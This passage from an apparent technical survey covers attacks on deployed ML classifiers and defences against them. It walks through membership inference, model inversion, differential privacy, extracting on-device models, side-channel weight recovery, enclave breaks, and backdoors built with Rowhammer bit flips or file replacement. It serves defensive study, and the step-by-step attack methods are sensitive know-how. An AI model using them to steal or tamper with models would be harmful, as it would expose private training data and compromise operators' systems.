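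These results show that a well-trained classifier is a poor tool for exposing large numbers of people, but they are less reassuring for anyone with an unusual record. Choquette-Choo and colleagues could always improve their attacks by targeting outliers, and an average over thousands of ordinary images is a poor measure of the risk to a patient with a rare combination of symptoms.

### Whether labels alone are safe

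LiRA needs scores, but an overfitted model can leak information about its training data even if the operator returns only labels, as some do to make copying harder. An attacker with a single label for a record can guess that the record was in the training data if the label is correct. If a model is right on all its training records and on 80% of new ones, this method guesses correctly 60% of the time on an equal mix of the two.

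Choquette-Choo and colleagues extract more information from labels by measuring how far a record lies from the decision boundary. For the payment filter, this distance is proportional to the score, so ranking blocked payments by either gives the same order. The researchers expected deep networks to behave similarly, and estimated the distances with HopSkipJump, the label-only evasion attack. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, the distance attack was 88.0% accurate, compared with 88.1% for an attack that used scores.

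MemGuard is a defence that disguises a classifier's confidence scores without changing any label. In tests on a dataset of shopping records, it reduced the accuracy of an attack that used those scores to infer whether a record was in the training data from 86.1% to 50%, the same as guessing. A label-only attack that added random noise to each record and counted how often the label stayed the same was 87.4% accurate with or without the defence.

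A classifier that returns only labels therefore still leaks information about its training data, but hiding the scores makes attacks more expensive. The distance attack needed about 2,500 queries per CIFAR-10 image to match the score attack, which cost about 25 cents. Those queries are clustered around a single image, so a defence that checks for similar queries may detect them.

The evidence for label-only attacks also comes from heavily overfitted models, some trained on only 2,500 images. Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured average accuracy, which does not show how many members an attack can identify with few false positives. *OSLO* (2024), which proposes a label-only attack that needs a single query, reports that earlier label-only attacks found few members at low false positive rates. An attacker who sees only labels may therefore find it harder to identify anyone reliably.

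### A typical face is not a training photo

Model inversion works back from a label to an input. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues showed that an attacker who knew a person's name and had access to a face recognition model could recover a recognizable image of that person. The attacker adjusts an image to raise the model's confidence that it shows the named person.

On larger networks, this search tends to produce images that look like nothing at all. Newer attacks therefore search among the outputs of a generator, a model trained on public images to turn a short list of numbers v into a realistic picture G(v). *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives the usual form of the search:

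minimize over v: L_id(T(G(v)), c) + γ · L_prior(v)

T is the target classifier and c is the chosen label. L_id is small when T assigns the picture to c with high confidence, L_prior is small when the picture is realistic, and γ sets the balance between them. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains that much of T's gradient is noise and that the generator helps by filtering out changes that would lead away from realistic images.

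The search looks for inputs that make the classifier confident, and these need not appear in the training data. If every input of the payment filter lies between 0 and 1, inverting the label "fraud" gives (1, 0, 1), a large purchase on a new account with a distant delivery address. It scores 1.5, the highest possible, but perhaps no customer ever made such a payment. Inverting a face recognition model likewise gives features that distinguish one person from the others, not the pose or background of a particular photo. A generator also fills in plausible details from public faces, so even a sharp image may contain details that are wrong.

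How much a typical input reveals about individuals depends on the label. A typical face for the label "smoker" combines many people and identifies none of them. When each label is one person, a typical face shows what that person looks like, so the attack exposes them without recovering any of their photos.

An attacker usually needs more than a classifier's answers to reconstruct training data exactly. NIST describes one attack that recovers a training record when the attacker already has all the others, and another that uses a network's parameters.

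### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns the comparison in the smoker example into a guarantee. Let M be a randomized training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. Luo and Li (2024), in *DeMem*, state the definition as follows. For every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε limits how much one record can change the probabilities, and δ allows for a small chance of exceeding that limit.

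The limit on membership inference follows directly. Suppose D contains a person's record and D′ does not, and let S be all the trained models for which the attacker would answer "member". The probability that M(D) falls in S is then the attack's true positive rate, and the probability that M(D′) does is its false positive rate. Therefore

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can identify at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or 0.27%, of training-set members. Random guessing identifies 0.1%. The limit rises to 2% at ε = 3 and 15% at ε = 5. Above about ε = 6.9, it exceeds 100% and no longer restricts the attacker at that false positive rate.

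The guarantee holds whether the attacker sees labels, scores or parameters, and however many queries the attacker sends. It doesn't hide the link between smoking and disease, since the link doesn't depend on any one person's data. For the same reason, it doesn't prevent property inference.

A differential privacy guarantee applies to one record, but a bank customer may have many. If a customer has ten payments in the training data and ε = 1 for each, the guarantee for that customer weakens to ε = 10. The probability of a given training result can then differ by a factor of up to about 22,000 depending on whether the customer's payments are included. To protect customers, a bank has to count all of a customer's payments as one record.

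The standard way to train a differentially private network is DP-SGD, which changes ordinary training in two places:

1. For each example in a batch, the program calculates separately how that example would change the parameters.
2. It shrinks any change longer than a fixed limit down to that limit.
3. It adds up the changes and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to the limit.
4. It adjusts the parameters by the noisy total.

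Differentially private training limits how much one record can contribute and adds noise to hide a contribution of that size. Each round of training still reveals a little more, so developers add up the privacy loss over all rounds to get ε.

Both changes make the model less accurate. In a CIFAR-100 test by Luo and Li, DP-SGD reduced accuracy from 70.14% to 54.13%, even though the noise was only 0.05 times the limit, far too little for a useful formal guarantee. Much of the lost accuracy was on typical images that had leaked little without the defense. Choquette-Choo and colleagues could match the accuracy of undefended models only with ε above 100. Combining DP-SGD with transfer learning reduced leakage with little loss of accuracy.

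Jebreel and Sánchez treat an ε of at most 1 as meaningful, but the values used in practice are often much larger. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 data. At that value, the formula limits an attacker only at false positive rates below about three in a billion. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) lists Google and Meta among the companies that have adopted DP-SGD.

A model with a large ε may still leak little, because the calculation assumes the worst case. Developers can test for leakage by attacking their own models. An attack that finds 14% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% implies that ε is at least ln 140, or about 4.9, when δ is zero. A failed attack doesn't set an upper limit on ε, since a better one might succeed. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) adds that two attacks can give the same estimate of ε even though only one confidently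 identifies any members.

### When robustness costs privacy

Protecting a classifier against evasion may make it leak more about its training data. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) compares ordinary and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. Membership inference, which predicts whether an example was in the training data, was 57.4% accurate on the ordinary model and up to 75.7% accurate on the adversarially trained one. Its advantage over random guessing was up to 3.5 times as large on the adversarially trained model. In the same comparison on a set of face images, it was 4.5 times as large.

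Adversarial training makes the model fit a whole region around each training image, so each image has more influence on the model. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model resisted attacks on 96% of its training images but only 47% of new ones, and an attacker can use that gap to infer which images were in the training set. This inference was more accurate against models trained with a larger perturbation budget, rising from 66.5% at a budget of 2/255 to 75.7% at 8/255.

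Song and colleagues measured average attack accuracy, but adversarially trained models also reveal membership at low false positive rates. When Luo and Li ran LiRA on such models, it identified 20.3% of training set members on CIFAR-10 and 67.2% on CIFAR-100 at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Adding DP-SGD to adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 81% to 39%. Luo and Li's own method, which penalizes large differences in loss between training examples, reduced the share of CIFAR-10 members identified from 20.3% to 12.4% and lowered accuracy by about one point, but it offers no formal guarantee.

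Robust models are also easier to invert. *Robust or Private?* (Mejia, Gamble and colleagues, 2019) points out that a search for an input that strongly activates a label usually ends at an adversarial example, which looks meaningless. Adversarial training removes many of these, so the search is more likely to find something recognizable. Conversely, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) argues that defences against inversion work by making models rely on patterns that small changes can reverse.

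Some models seemed to be exceptions to this trade-off. Adversarially trained classifiers leaked much less to inversion than expected from their robustness, and some newer defences appeared to provide privacy without making models easier to fool. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) extends the trade-off to these models by adapting the attacks, much as adaptive attacks exposed weak defences against evasion.

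Protecting privacy can weaken robustness in turn. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reports that models trained with DP-SGD tend to be easier to fool. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) analyzes small networks theoretically and attributes part of the effect to the noise that DP-SGD adds. But other researchers have trained private models that were also robust, and Luo and Li note that nobody has proved the conflict unavoidable.

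Certified robustness can also protect the privacy of the person whose input is being classified. If every input within some distance of theirs gets the same label, someone who sees only the label cannot tell which of those inputs produced it. *Robust Privacy* (2026) builds a guarantee on this idea, but the guarantee covers only what an answer reveals about the input, so it does not replace differential privacy in training, which protects the training data.

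Adversarial training can expose private training data, so an operator has to weigh that risk against the risk of crafted inputs for each classifier. The privacy risk is small for a malware filter trained on public files, but it is larger for a hospital that trains a diagnostic model on its patients' scans, and the hospital may seldom receive an image crafted to fool the model.

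## Reading a model from the device or server that runs it

An attacker with access to the machine that runs a classifier may be able to read the classifier's parameters directly, instead of extracting them through queries. The OWASP AI Exchange calls this a direct runtime model leak. The attacker may take the parameters from storage, from memory or in transit, or infer them from physical traces such as the chip's power use.

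Stealing the payment filter would gain an attacker little, since four queries that return scores already reveal every parameter. But query attacks have recovered exact weights only from small networks, so theft is the more realistic way to get an exact copy of a large one.

A stolen copy also makes other attacks easier. It gives the attacker white-box access and lets them test as many inputs as they like on their own computer, where the operator can't limit or log their queries. It also helps with membership inference, because the attacker can see the model's scores even if the service returns only labels.

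### Models inside phone apps

Many phone apps include a model so that they can work without a network connection and keep the user's data on the phone. Anyone who downloads the app then has the model file.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) found on-device models in 1,468 of 46,753 Android apps collected from Google Play and two Chinese stores. The study identified encrypted files by their entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look, on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted models scored close to 8, and unencrypted ones typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. In 602 of the apps (41%), the models had no encryption. Only 26% of the apps from Google Play protected their models, compared with 66% of those from the store 360 Mobile Assistant. Of the 6,522 individual models, 4,254 (65%) were unprotected.

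In *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the same detection tool on about 210,000 app packages from 2020 onwards. Of the 16,500 models they found, 48.81% were readable. Only about 3,000 of the models were distinct, and 33.83% of those were readable. The overall share is lower than in the earlier study, but it rose over the four years the sample covers.

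An attacker doesn't always need to understand a model's format to use it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes DeMistify, a tool that generates scripts to make an app run its own model for the attacker. The tool worked on 1,250 of 1,511 top apps. One possible motive is to avoid license fees, since one supplier of face recognition software charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a license that works offline.

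Apple's operating systems contain readable models too. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined 1,137 model files and bundles and concluded that 368 of them (32%) exposed their parameters. Their test was lenient, since 43 of the 281 weight files it flagged had only identical values in the part it sampled. The researchers also tried attacks offline on a copy of the text message filter for Indian English, where inserting invisible characters between letters changed the label of 13 of 20 messages. Next to the US-English filter, they found a file showing that it labels a message promotional at a score of 0.85 or higher, which tells a spammer how far a message's score has to fall.

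Apple declined three of the researchers' reports because the problems did not cross a security boundary. Those reports concerned a crash and leaked internal names, so Apple's reply did not cover the exposed weights.

### Why encrypting the file is not enough

Encrypting the model file protects the model only if the decrypted version never appears where a thief can read it. A thief who unpacks the app can't use the encrypted file without the key. But in practice, the app decrypts the model in the phone's memory before using it, and a thief who owns the phone can read it there. Methods for computing with encrypted weights exist, but Nayan and colleagues consider them far too slow for real apps.

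Sun and colleagues tested the weak point with a deliberately simple tool that watched a running app and, by default, copied large blocks of memory just before the app released them. They tried 82 apps, got the model to run in 29, and recovered a decrypted model from 18 of those (62%). The same models appeared in 347 apps.

Extra layers of encryption did not protect one loan app's models. The app encrypted each model, bundled them and encrypted the bundle, but the decrypted models still ended up in memory. A malware detector left its model readable and encrypted the features it fed to the model, but the researchers recovered those as well.

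This kind of theft is hard to automate. When Nayan and colleagues tried the same tool on ten encrypted models, they recovered none completely. Some apps could not run with the tool attached, and others required a local phone number or bank account before running the model. *THEMIS* (2025) reports that the memory method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models in a pilot study. Encryption therefore hinders the theft of thousands of models, but it may not stop an attacker who wants a particular one. It also adds little delay, since decrypting a one-megabyte file took 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone. However, some developers undermine this protection by shipping the key inside the app.

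Obfuscation disguises the model, for example by removing the names of its layers or converting it to program code. This makes the model harder to understand, but a thief may still be able to run it. Compilation can also be reversed. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes REDLC, which uses machine learning to turn compiled networks back into a standard format.

### What a chip gives away while it computes

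Some devices keep the weights encrypted in memory and decrypt them only inside the chip. The chip still has to process the decrypted weights, as *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) points out. A side-channel attack measures the chip's timing, power use and electromagnetic emissions, which depend on what it processes.

The structure of a network is easier to recover than its weights. Hardware usually computes one layer after another, and layers of different types and sizes take different amounts of time and draw power in different patterns. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, put a $3 magnetic sensor on a graphics card's power cable and recovered detailed layer settings from the signal produced by a single query. They needed to know the input's dimensions but not its content.

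A single weight has a much smaller effect on the signal. An attacker can find it because a chip adds up a weighted sum in steps, and its emission often rises with the number of ones in the binary number it is handling. Suppose a chip stores the payment filter's first weight as the whole number 20, and the attacker sends the inputs 1, 3 and 13. The products are 20, 60 and 260, which contain two, four and two ones in binary. If the weight were 23, the products would contain four, three and five ones. The attacker works out the pattern for every possible weight and keeps the weight whose pattern best matches the measurements. A weight of 40 would fit as well as 20, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end, but later steps of the sum can distinguish the two.

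Once the attacker knows the first weight, the next step of the sum depends on only one unknown weight. For three 16-bit weights, the attacker tests at most 65,536 guesses for each weight, instead of about 280 trillion combinations of all three.

In 2019, Batina and colleagues recovered weights from microcontrollers running at 20 and 84 MHz by measuring their emissions. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues extended this kind of attack to the graphics processors of two Nvidia Jetson boards, which are small computers for devices such as cameras and drones. Their attacker must know the network's design and inputs, own an identical board to practice on, open the target device, and place a probe on it.

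| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Collecting measurements | 10 days | 1 day |
| Aligning them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Computing each weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

The target network has millions of parameters. At six minutes per weight, one computer would need more than 11 years to recover a million weights, though an attacker could divide the work among many machines. Deeper layers on the Orin Nano are harder because each step of the sum adds four products at once, so the attacker has to guess four weights together. Horvath and colleagues say that they lacked the resources to copy the whole network but that a well-funded company or state would have them. No one copied a whole network of this size in their study or in the earlier work they compare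 it with.

Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access. This is little help to a company that sells cameras to the public, because buyers have physical access to them. Manufacturers can also add metal shielding or electrical noise, or make the chip shuffle the order of its multiplications, although shuffling slows the chip.

Newer work covers other hardware. TPUXtract (Kurian et al., 2025) extracts hyperparameters, such as the type and size of each layer, from Google's Edge TPU chips. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes adding side-channel protection to those chips. *Kraken* (2026) makes attacks on graphics processors more efficient and detects leakage from an Nvidia RTX 4090 in the far field, without a probe next to the chip. The far-field measurement was a proof of concept and did not steal a complete model.

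### Enclaves and attestation

Sun and colleagues contacted 12 vendors after finding readable models. Five replied, and one was waiting for hardware that could protect its models. The usual proposal is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an area that the processor shields from other software on the machine, including the operating system. In server enclaves, the processor also encrypts the memory.

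Before sending a model to an enclave on someone else's machine, the operator needs evidence that the enclave is genuine. Attestation provides it:

1. The operator computes a hash of the program that will run the model.
2. The processor loads the program into the enclave and computes the hash of what it loaded.
3. The processor puts this hash in a report and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
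4. The operator checks the signature and compares the hashes. If they match, the operator sends the model's decryption key over a connection that ends inside the enclave.
5. The enclave decrypts the model and starts answering queries.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's server enclaves, lists what the operator still has to trust, including the manufacturer's silicon, firmware and handling of keys. Attestation proves which code the enclave loaded but does not prove that the code is correct, so an approved program with a bug that printed the weights would still pass every check.

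Running a whole network inside an enclave on a phone or other small device can take up to 50 times as long as running it outside, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023). At that rate, a face check that normally takes 20 milliseconds would take a second. Much of the delay comes from doing without the graphics processor. In Sun and colleagues' study, 54% of the apps with on-device models used one.

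### Shielding only part of the network

Developers have tried to avoid the delay by keeping part of the network in the enclave and running the rest on the graphics processor. They assume that the exposed part reveals little more than the classifier's answers do.

Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on five published schemes. Their attacker downloaded a public model with the same design as the target, replaced its weights with any of the target's weights that the scheme exposed, and trained the result on the target's answers. The number of queries was less than 1% of the number of training examples. The table gives the accuracy of stolen copies of one CIFAR-10 classifier. It also gives the average accuracy over 12 combinations of network and dataset, as a multiple of the accuracy under full shielding.

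| What the enclave protects | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Average relative to full shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.91% | 4.28 |
| Nonlinear steps, with the other weights disguised | 91.58% | 4.28 |
| The first four layers | 93.94% | 4.03 |
| The last layer | 87.55% | 3.92 |
| The largest 1% of weights | 89.92% | 3.91 |
| A random 20% of layers | 92.61% | 3.76 |
| All privately trained weights | 31.40% | 1.23 |
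| The whole network | 19.88% | 1.00 |

Partial shielding fails because developers usually start from a public model and continue training it on private data, which changes weights throughout the network. Every exposed layer therefore contains some of what the model learned from the private data, and the public model is a good substitute for the hidden layers.

The scheme in the second row, ShadowNet, disguises the exposed weights by scaling and reordering them. Suppose the bank had developed its payment filter from a public one with weights (1.8, −1.1, 0.6), and multiplied its own weights by a secret 3 to get (6, −3, 1.5). Scaling doesn't change their direction, so their cosine with the public weights is still 0.995. In a layer with hundreds of such lists, an attacker can use this similarity to match each disguised list with its public counterpart. Zhang and colleagues could recover 95% of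 ShadowNet's disguised weights.

A later scheme, ArrowCloak, also hides the directions by adding a mask to the weights. It builds the mask from a small number of shared patterns to reduce the enclave's computation. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke the scheme by finding those patterns with a standard matrix calculation and removing them. The attack needs the public starting model and the disguised weights, but no queries to the target.

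Zhang and colleagues' own method, TEESlice (second-to-last row of the table), leaves the public model unchanged outside the enclave and trains small private additions that stay inside, so the exposed weights contain nothing learned from private data. They report no loss of accuracy and less than a tenth of the other schemes' overhead. This is a sounder design than disguising trained weights, although stolen copies were still somewhat more accurate than under full shielding. *TensorShield* (2025) instead protects only the most sensitive weights. Its developers report that it runs on average 4.32 times as fast as full shielding and that stolen copies are only 1.03 times as accurate. Those figures need independent testing, because partial shielding has failed before under attacks its designers did not try.

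The last row also overstates the protection that full shielding gives. An attacker facing an enclave can still query the model, and Zhang and colleagues used a fairly simple query attack. With a supply of unlabeled images, Jagielski and colleagues needed only 250 queries to make a far more accurate copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier.

### Physical attacks on server enclaves

Enclaves are more practical on servers, where Intel, AMD and Nvidia now offer versions that cover whole virtual machines or graphics processors. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on these enclaves. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack uses a device costing under $1,000 to record traffic between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory.

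That traffic is encrypted, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that as long as the key stays the same, the processor turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext every time. An observer who records the traffic can therefore recognize repeated values and gradually infer secrets from them. Battering RAM, a related attack from 2025, exploits the same weakness by making several addresses map to one location in memory.

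TEE.fail extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can forge the report in step 3 of the list above. The operator would see a valid signature and the right hash, and would send the model's decryption key to an unprotected machine. SecurityWeek reports that stolen keys can also compromise Nvidia's protection for graphics processors.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation, because physical attacks are out of scope for its enclaves. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats physical attacks as out of scope. According to *TEE Anchor*, a real fix requires new encryption hardware inside the processor. An earlier Intel enclave for consumer machines resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write.

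The manufacturers' position is reasonable for an operator who rents servers in a guarded data center, but not for one whose model runs on a client's premises, because the client has physical access and may have a reason to use it. An attestation report does not show where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes combining the report with a statement signed by the cloud provider, so that the operator can check that the machine is in the provider's data center. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends hosting enclaves with a neutral company that has no incentive to attack either side.

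Guards can't stop an attack that needs only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one against AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. It exploited flaws in the security processor's firmware handling and access controls to extract a root secret that attestation relies on.

### Keeping the model on the operator's own server

An operator can avoid many of these problems by running the model on its own server, where customers cannot unpack the file or attach a probe. An attacker then has to break into the server or copy the model through queries, which the operator can log and limit. However, the service needs a network connection, each answer takes longer, the operator pays for the computing, and users' data leaves their devices.

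Sun and colleagues found almost as many apps with remote models (1,341) as with on-device ones (1,468), but none of the remote models they identified did security-critical work. Apps kept security-critical models on the phone, where they could respond to live video. 872 apps used on-device models for liveness detection, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera instead of a photo. The people with the strongest reason to fool these models could therefore study them on their own phones.

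A bank can easily keep its payment filter on a server, because every payment has to reach the bank. A car cannot wait for a server to recognize a stop sign, so the model has to run in the car, and the maker has to plan for someone reading the model. A loan app could use a small model on the phone to help the customer take a usable video, and then check the video with a different model on its server before paying out a loan.

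## Changing a model after it has been deployed

Tampering means changing the function that a deployed classifier computes. An attacker who can write to the file or memory that holds the model can change the decisions of the operator's service, whereas stealing a copy leaves the original working as before. In the notation h_θ(x), evasion changes only the input x, while tampering changes the parameters θ or the structure h, so that an unaltered input gets a different answer. A fraudster who evades a payment filter has to craft each payment, but one who tampers with the filter may get ordinary fraudulent payments through. The altered filter also processes every other customer's payments.

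An attacker can change a deployed model by altering its stored or loaded parameters directly or, if the model is still learning, by sending it inputs that teach it the wrong thing. Poisoning before release also changes the parameters, but in that case the operator unknowingly tests and approves the poisoned model. When the tampering happens after release, a clean version exists and the operator can compare the running model with it. This comparison is harder for a model that keeps learning from live data, because its parameters are supposed to change.

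### One bit of one weight

Many deployed networks save memory by storing each weight as an 8-bit whole number, which the software multiplies by a fixed step size. With a step of 1/32, the payment filter's weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 become 64, −32 and 16. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, give the usual encoding, known as two's complement. For eight bits b₇ to b₀, each 0 or 1, it is

stored number = −128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + 16b₄ + 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀

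The number 64 is 01000000. Flipping its top bit gives 11000000, which is −128 + 64 = −64, so the weight on x1 changes from 2 to −2. The example payment (1.0, 0.4, 0.4) then scores

z = −2(1.0) − 0.4 + 0.5(0.4) − 1 = −3.2

instead of 0.8, and the filter lets it pass. Other flips have very different effects:

| Flipped bit | Change in the weight | Score of the example payment | Effect on the filter |
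|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bit, weight on x1 | 2 to 2.03 | 0.83 | Almost none |
| Top bit, weight on x1 | 2 to −2 | −3.2 | Blocks nothing, if inputs lie between 0 and 1 |
| Top bit, weight on x2 | −1 to 3 | 2.4 | Blocks every customer with x2 above 1/3 |
| Top bit, weight on x3 | 0.5 to −3.5 | −0.8 | Passes most payments with a distant delivery address |

A bank would soon notice a filter that blocked nothing. The flip in the last row is harder to spot, because payments for goods delivered to the customer's home (x3 = 0) score exactly as before. The flip works as a backdoor triggered by a distant address.

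### How one program disturbs another's memory

An attacker can use an effect called Rowhammer to flip bits in another program's data without permission to write to it. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. Reading one row repeatedly makes the cells in neighboring rows leak faster, and a cell that loses enough charge before its next refresh changes its value.

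An attacker can flip only certain bits in memory. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 0.05% of cells are vulnerable, and that each chip has its own pattern of them. Attackers therefore try to get the victim's data placed so that the bit they want to change falls on a vulnerable cell. If the vulnerable cells are scattered at random and half of them flip in the required direction, about one in 4,000 memory pages (blocks of 4,096 bytes) would be suitable for one particular bit, so the attacker would have to search about 16 megabytes. For two particular bits on the same page, only about one page in 16 million would be suitable, and the search would grow to about 66 gigabytes. Much of the research has therefore tried to do more damage with fewer flips.

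### From crippled models to hidden triggers

Rakin and colleagues developed a method for choosing which bits to flip. Their search computes how strongly each bit affects the loss, tries flipping the most influential bit in each layer, keeps the flip that raises the loss most, and repeats. The choice of bits matters a great deal in 8-bit networks. Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million ruined an image classifier, while flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

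In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) carried out such attacks on real memory, searching only among bits that could be flipped in the machine's chips. They also tested whether guarding only the most dangerous bits would protect the network. Over ten rounds, they treated the bits found so far as protected and searched again. The attack remained about as effective because the network had so many other sensitive bits.

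*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) extended Rowhammer to the memory of an Nvidia A6000 graphics card. The targeted models stored their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, which have an exponent, as in scientific notation. Flipping the top exponent bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, and one weight that large can outweigh everything else the network computes. The researchers tried each of four bit flips 50 times per model, moving the model in memory so that the flip hit a different weight each time. Two of the flips landed on the top exponent bit and destroyed the accuracy of all five models tested. The other two landed on less significant bits and never reduced accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

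A crippled model attracts attention, so a fraudster would usually prefer a backdoor. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, an attack that creates one with a single bit flip. The attacker looks for a weight in the last layer that can grow, for example from 0.75 to 1.5, without much effect on ordinary inputs. The attacker then computes a faint image pattern that strongly activates the unit feeding that weight. If the pattern raises the unit's output from 0.1 to 10, the enlarged weight contributes 15 to the score of the attacker's chosen label. The attack needs both the flip and the pattern. On CIFAR-10, the pattern without the flip produced the chosen label 14% of the time, and the flip without the pattern 10%, which is the rate for guessing among ten labels.

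OneFlip targets 32-bit weights, and *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a similar attack on quantized models, whose weights, like the payment filter's, are integers stored in fewer bits.

Roy and colleagues argue that many earlier backdoor attacks are unreliable on real hardware because hammering also flips bits that the attacker didn't choose. Their method first maps which bits a given chip will flip, then arranges the model in memory so that all the flips together create the backdoor.

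| Attack | Models | Bits flipped | Result | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues | ResNet-18 on ImageNet, 8-bit | 13 | Accuracy falls from 69.8% to 0.1% | The weights, and some way to flip the chosen bits |
| Yao and colleagues | 12 networks, 8-bit | 2 to 24 | Accuracy close to guessing, within minutes | The weights and a program on the same machine |
| Lin and colleagues | Five ImageNet networks, 16-bit | 1 | ResNet50 falls from 80.26% to 0.08% in the best attempt with one flip | A share of the same graphics card, with error correction off |
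| Li, Meng and colleagues | Four image networks, 32-bit | 1 | Trigger works at least 99.3% of the time, and accuracy falls by at most 0.16 points | The weights and a program on the same machine |
| Roy and colleagues | ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, 8-bit and 32-bit | All that the chosen pages produce | Trigger works almost 90% of the time, with accuracy above 83% | The weights, a program on the same machine and a map of its memory |

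Li, Meng and colleagues themselves rate the practical risk of OneFlip as low, because many companies keep their models secret and the attacker's program has to run on the same machine. Secrecy is the weaker obstacle, because the GPUHammer attack didn't use any knowledge of the model's weights, and attackers can sometimes steal or copy weights. Researchers are also trying to make more precise attacks work without that knowledge. In *Tossing in the Dark*, Wang, Tang and colleagues attack models whose details are only partly known, and *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) addresses attackers who don't know the parameters.

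Attackers find it harder to do without sharing a machine with the classifier. An operator can prevent the attacks in the table by using hardware that runs nobody else's programs, unless someone breaks in first. Cloud customers can get much of the same protection by renting a whole graphics card or one with partitioned memory, since Lin and colleagues' attack requires both parties' data to be in the same memory bank.

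### Replaced models in apps

When a model ships inside a phone app, the attacker doesn't need to disturb any memory and can edit the file. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, add a backdoor to a finished model without retraining it. Their method attaches a small second network that looks for a trigger object, such as a handwritten sign, and combines the two networks as

output = m × (attacker's output) + (1 − m) × (original output)

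where m is 1 if the trigger is in view and 0 otherwise. With triggers photographed by 30 volunteers, the method worked 93.5% of the time. It slowed the host models by less than two milliseconds and lowered their accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, mainly because the detector sometimes saw a trigger that wasn't there.

The researchers then applied the attack automatically to 116 Android apps, and 54 ran normally with the altered model. One was a payment app with more than 100 million downloads. In a face authentication app, a person who held up the trigger sign could pass as someone else. VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, flagged none of the altered apps. These engines mostly scan program code, which the attack leaves unchanged.

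The replacement worked technically in the 54 apps, but the attacker still has to get the altered app onto a phone. Most users would have to install it from an unofficial source. The attacker might also intercept a model that an app downloads separately, or change one that the app keeps in shared storage. The attack is easier for a dishonest user, who can install an altered loan app on their own phone to fool its face check. The attack failed on 62 apps, 34 of them because they would not run after repackaging. The other failures came from file formats and input types that the researchers' tool didn't yet support.

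### What a checksum at loading proves

A common protection is to compute a checksum of the model file when the program loads it and compare the result with the value recorded at release. The argument is that a matching file is the approved one, so the running classifier must be the approved classifier.

Some checksums can match even when the file has changed. Suppose the bank's checksum is the sum of the payment filter's four stored numbers, 64 − 32 + 16 − 32 = 16, where the last −32 represents the constant, −1. If an attacker swaps the weights on x1 and x3, the sum is still 16, but the example payment now scores −0.1 and passes. A cryptographic hash would change, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file with the same hash under a modern standard.

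A hash check still fails if the attacker can replace the recorded hash along with the model file. A digital signature prevents this, because the operator signs the hash with a private key kept elsewhere and the program checks the signature with a public key. An attacker can still reinstall an older model that the operator signed, so the signed data should include a version number, and the program should refuse old versions. On a phone, the check runs on a device that the attacker may control, and a skilled attacker can try to remove the check from the app.

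Even a perfect check of the model file doesn't establish that the running classifier is unaltered. Rowhammer changes the copy in memory after the check, while the file on disk still matches its signature. An attacker can also change the classifier's behavior without altering the weights. A computer keeps a table of where each block of a program's data lies in memory. The attack in *Deep TROJ* (2024) flips bits in an entry of that table, so that the classifier reads a different block in place of some of its weights. The original block may still be intact, in which case a direct check of it would find nothing wrong.

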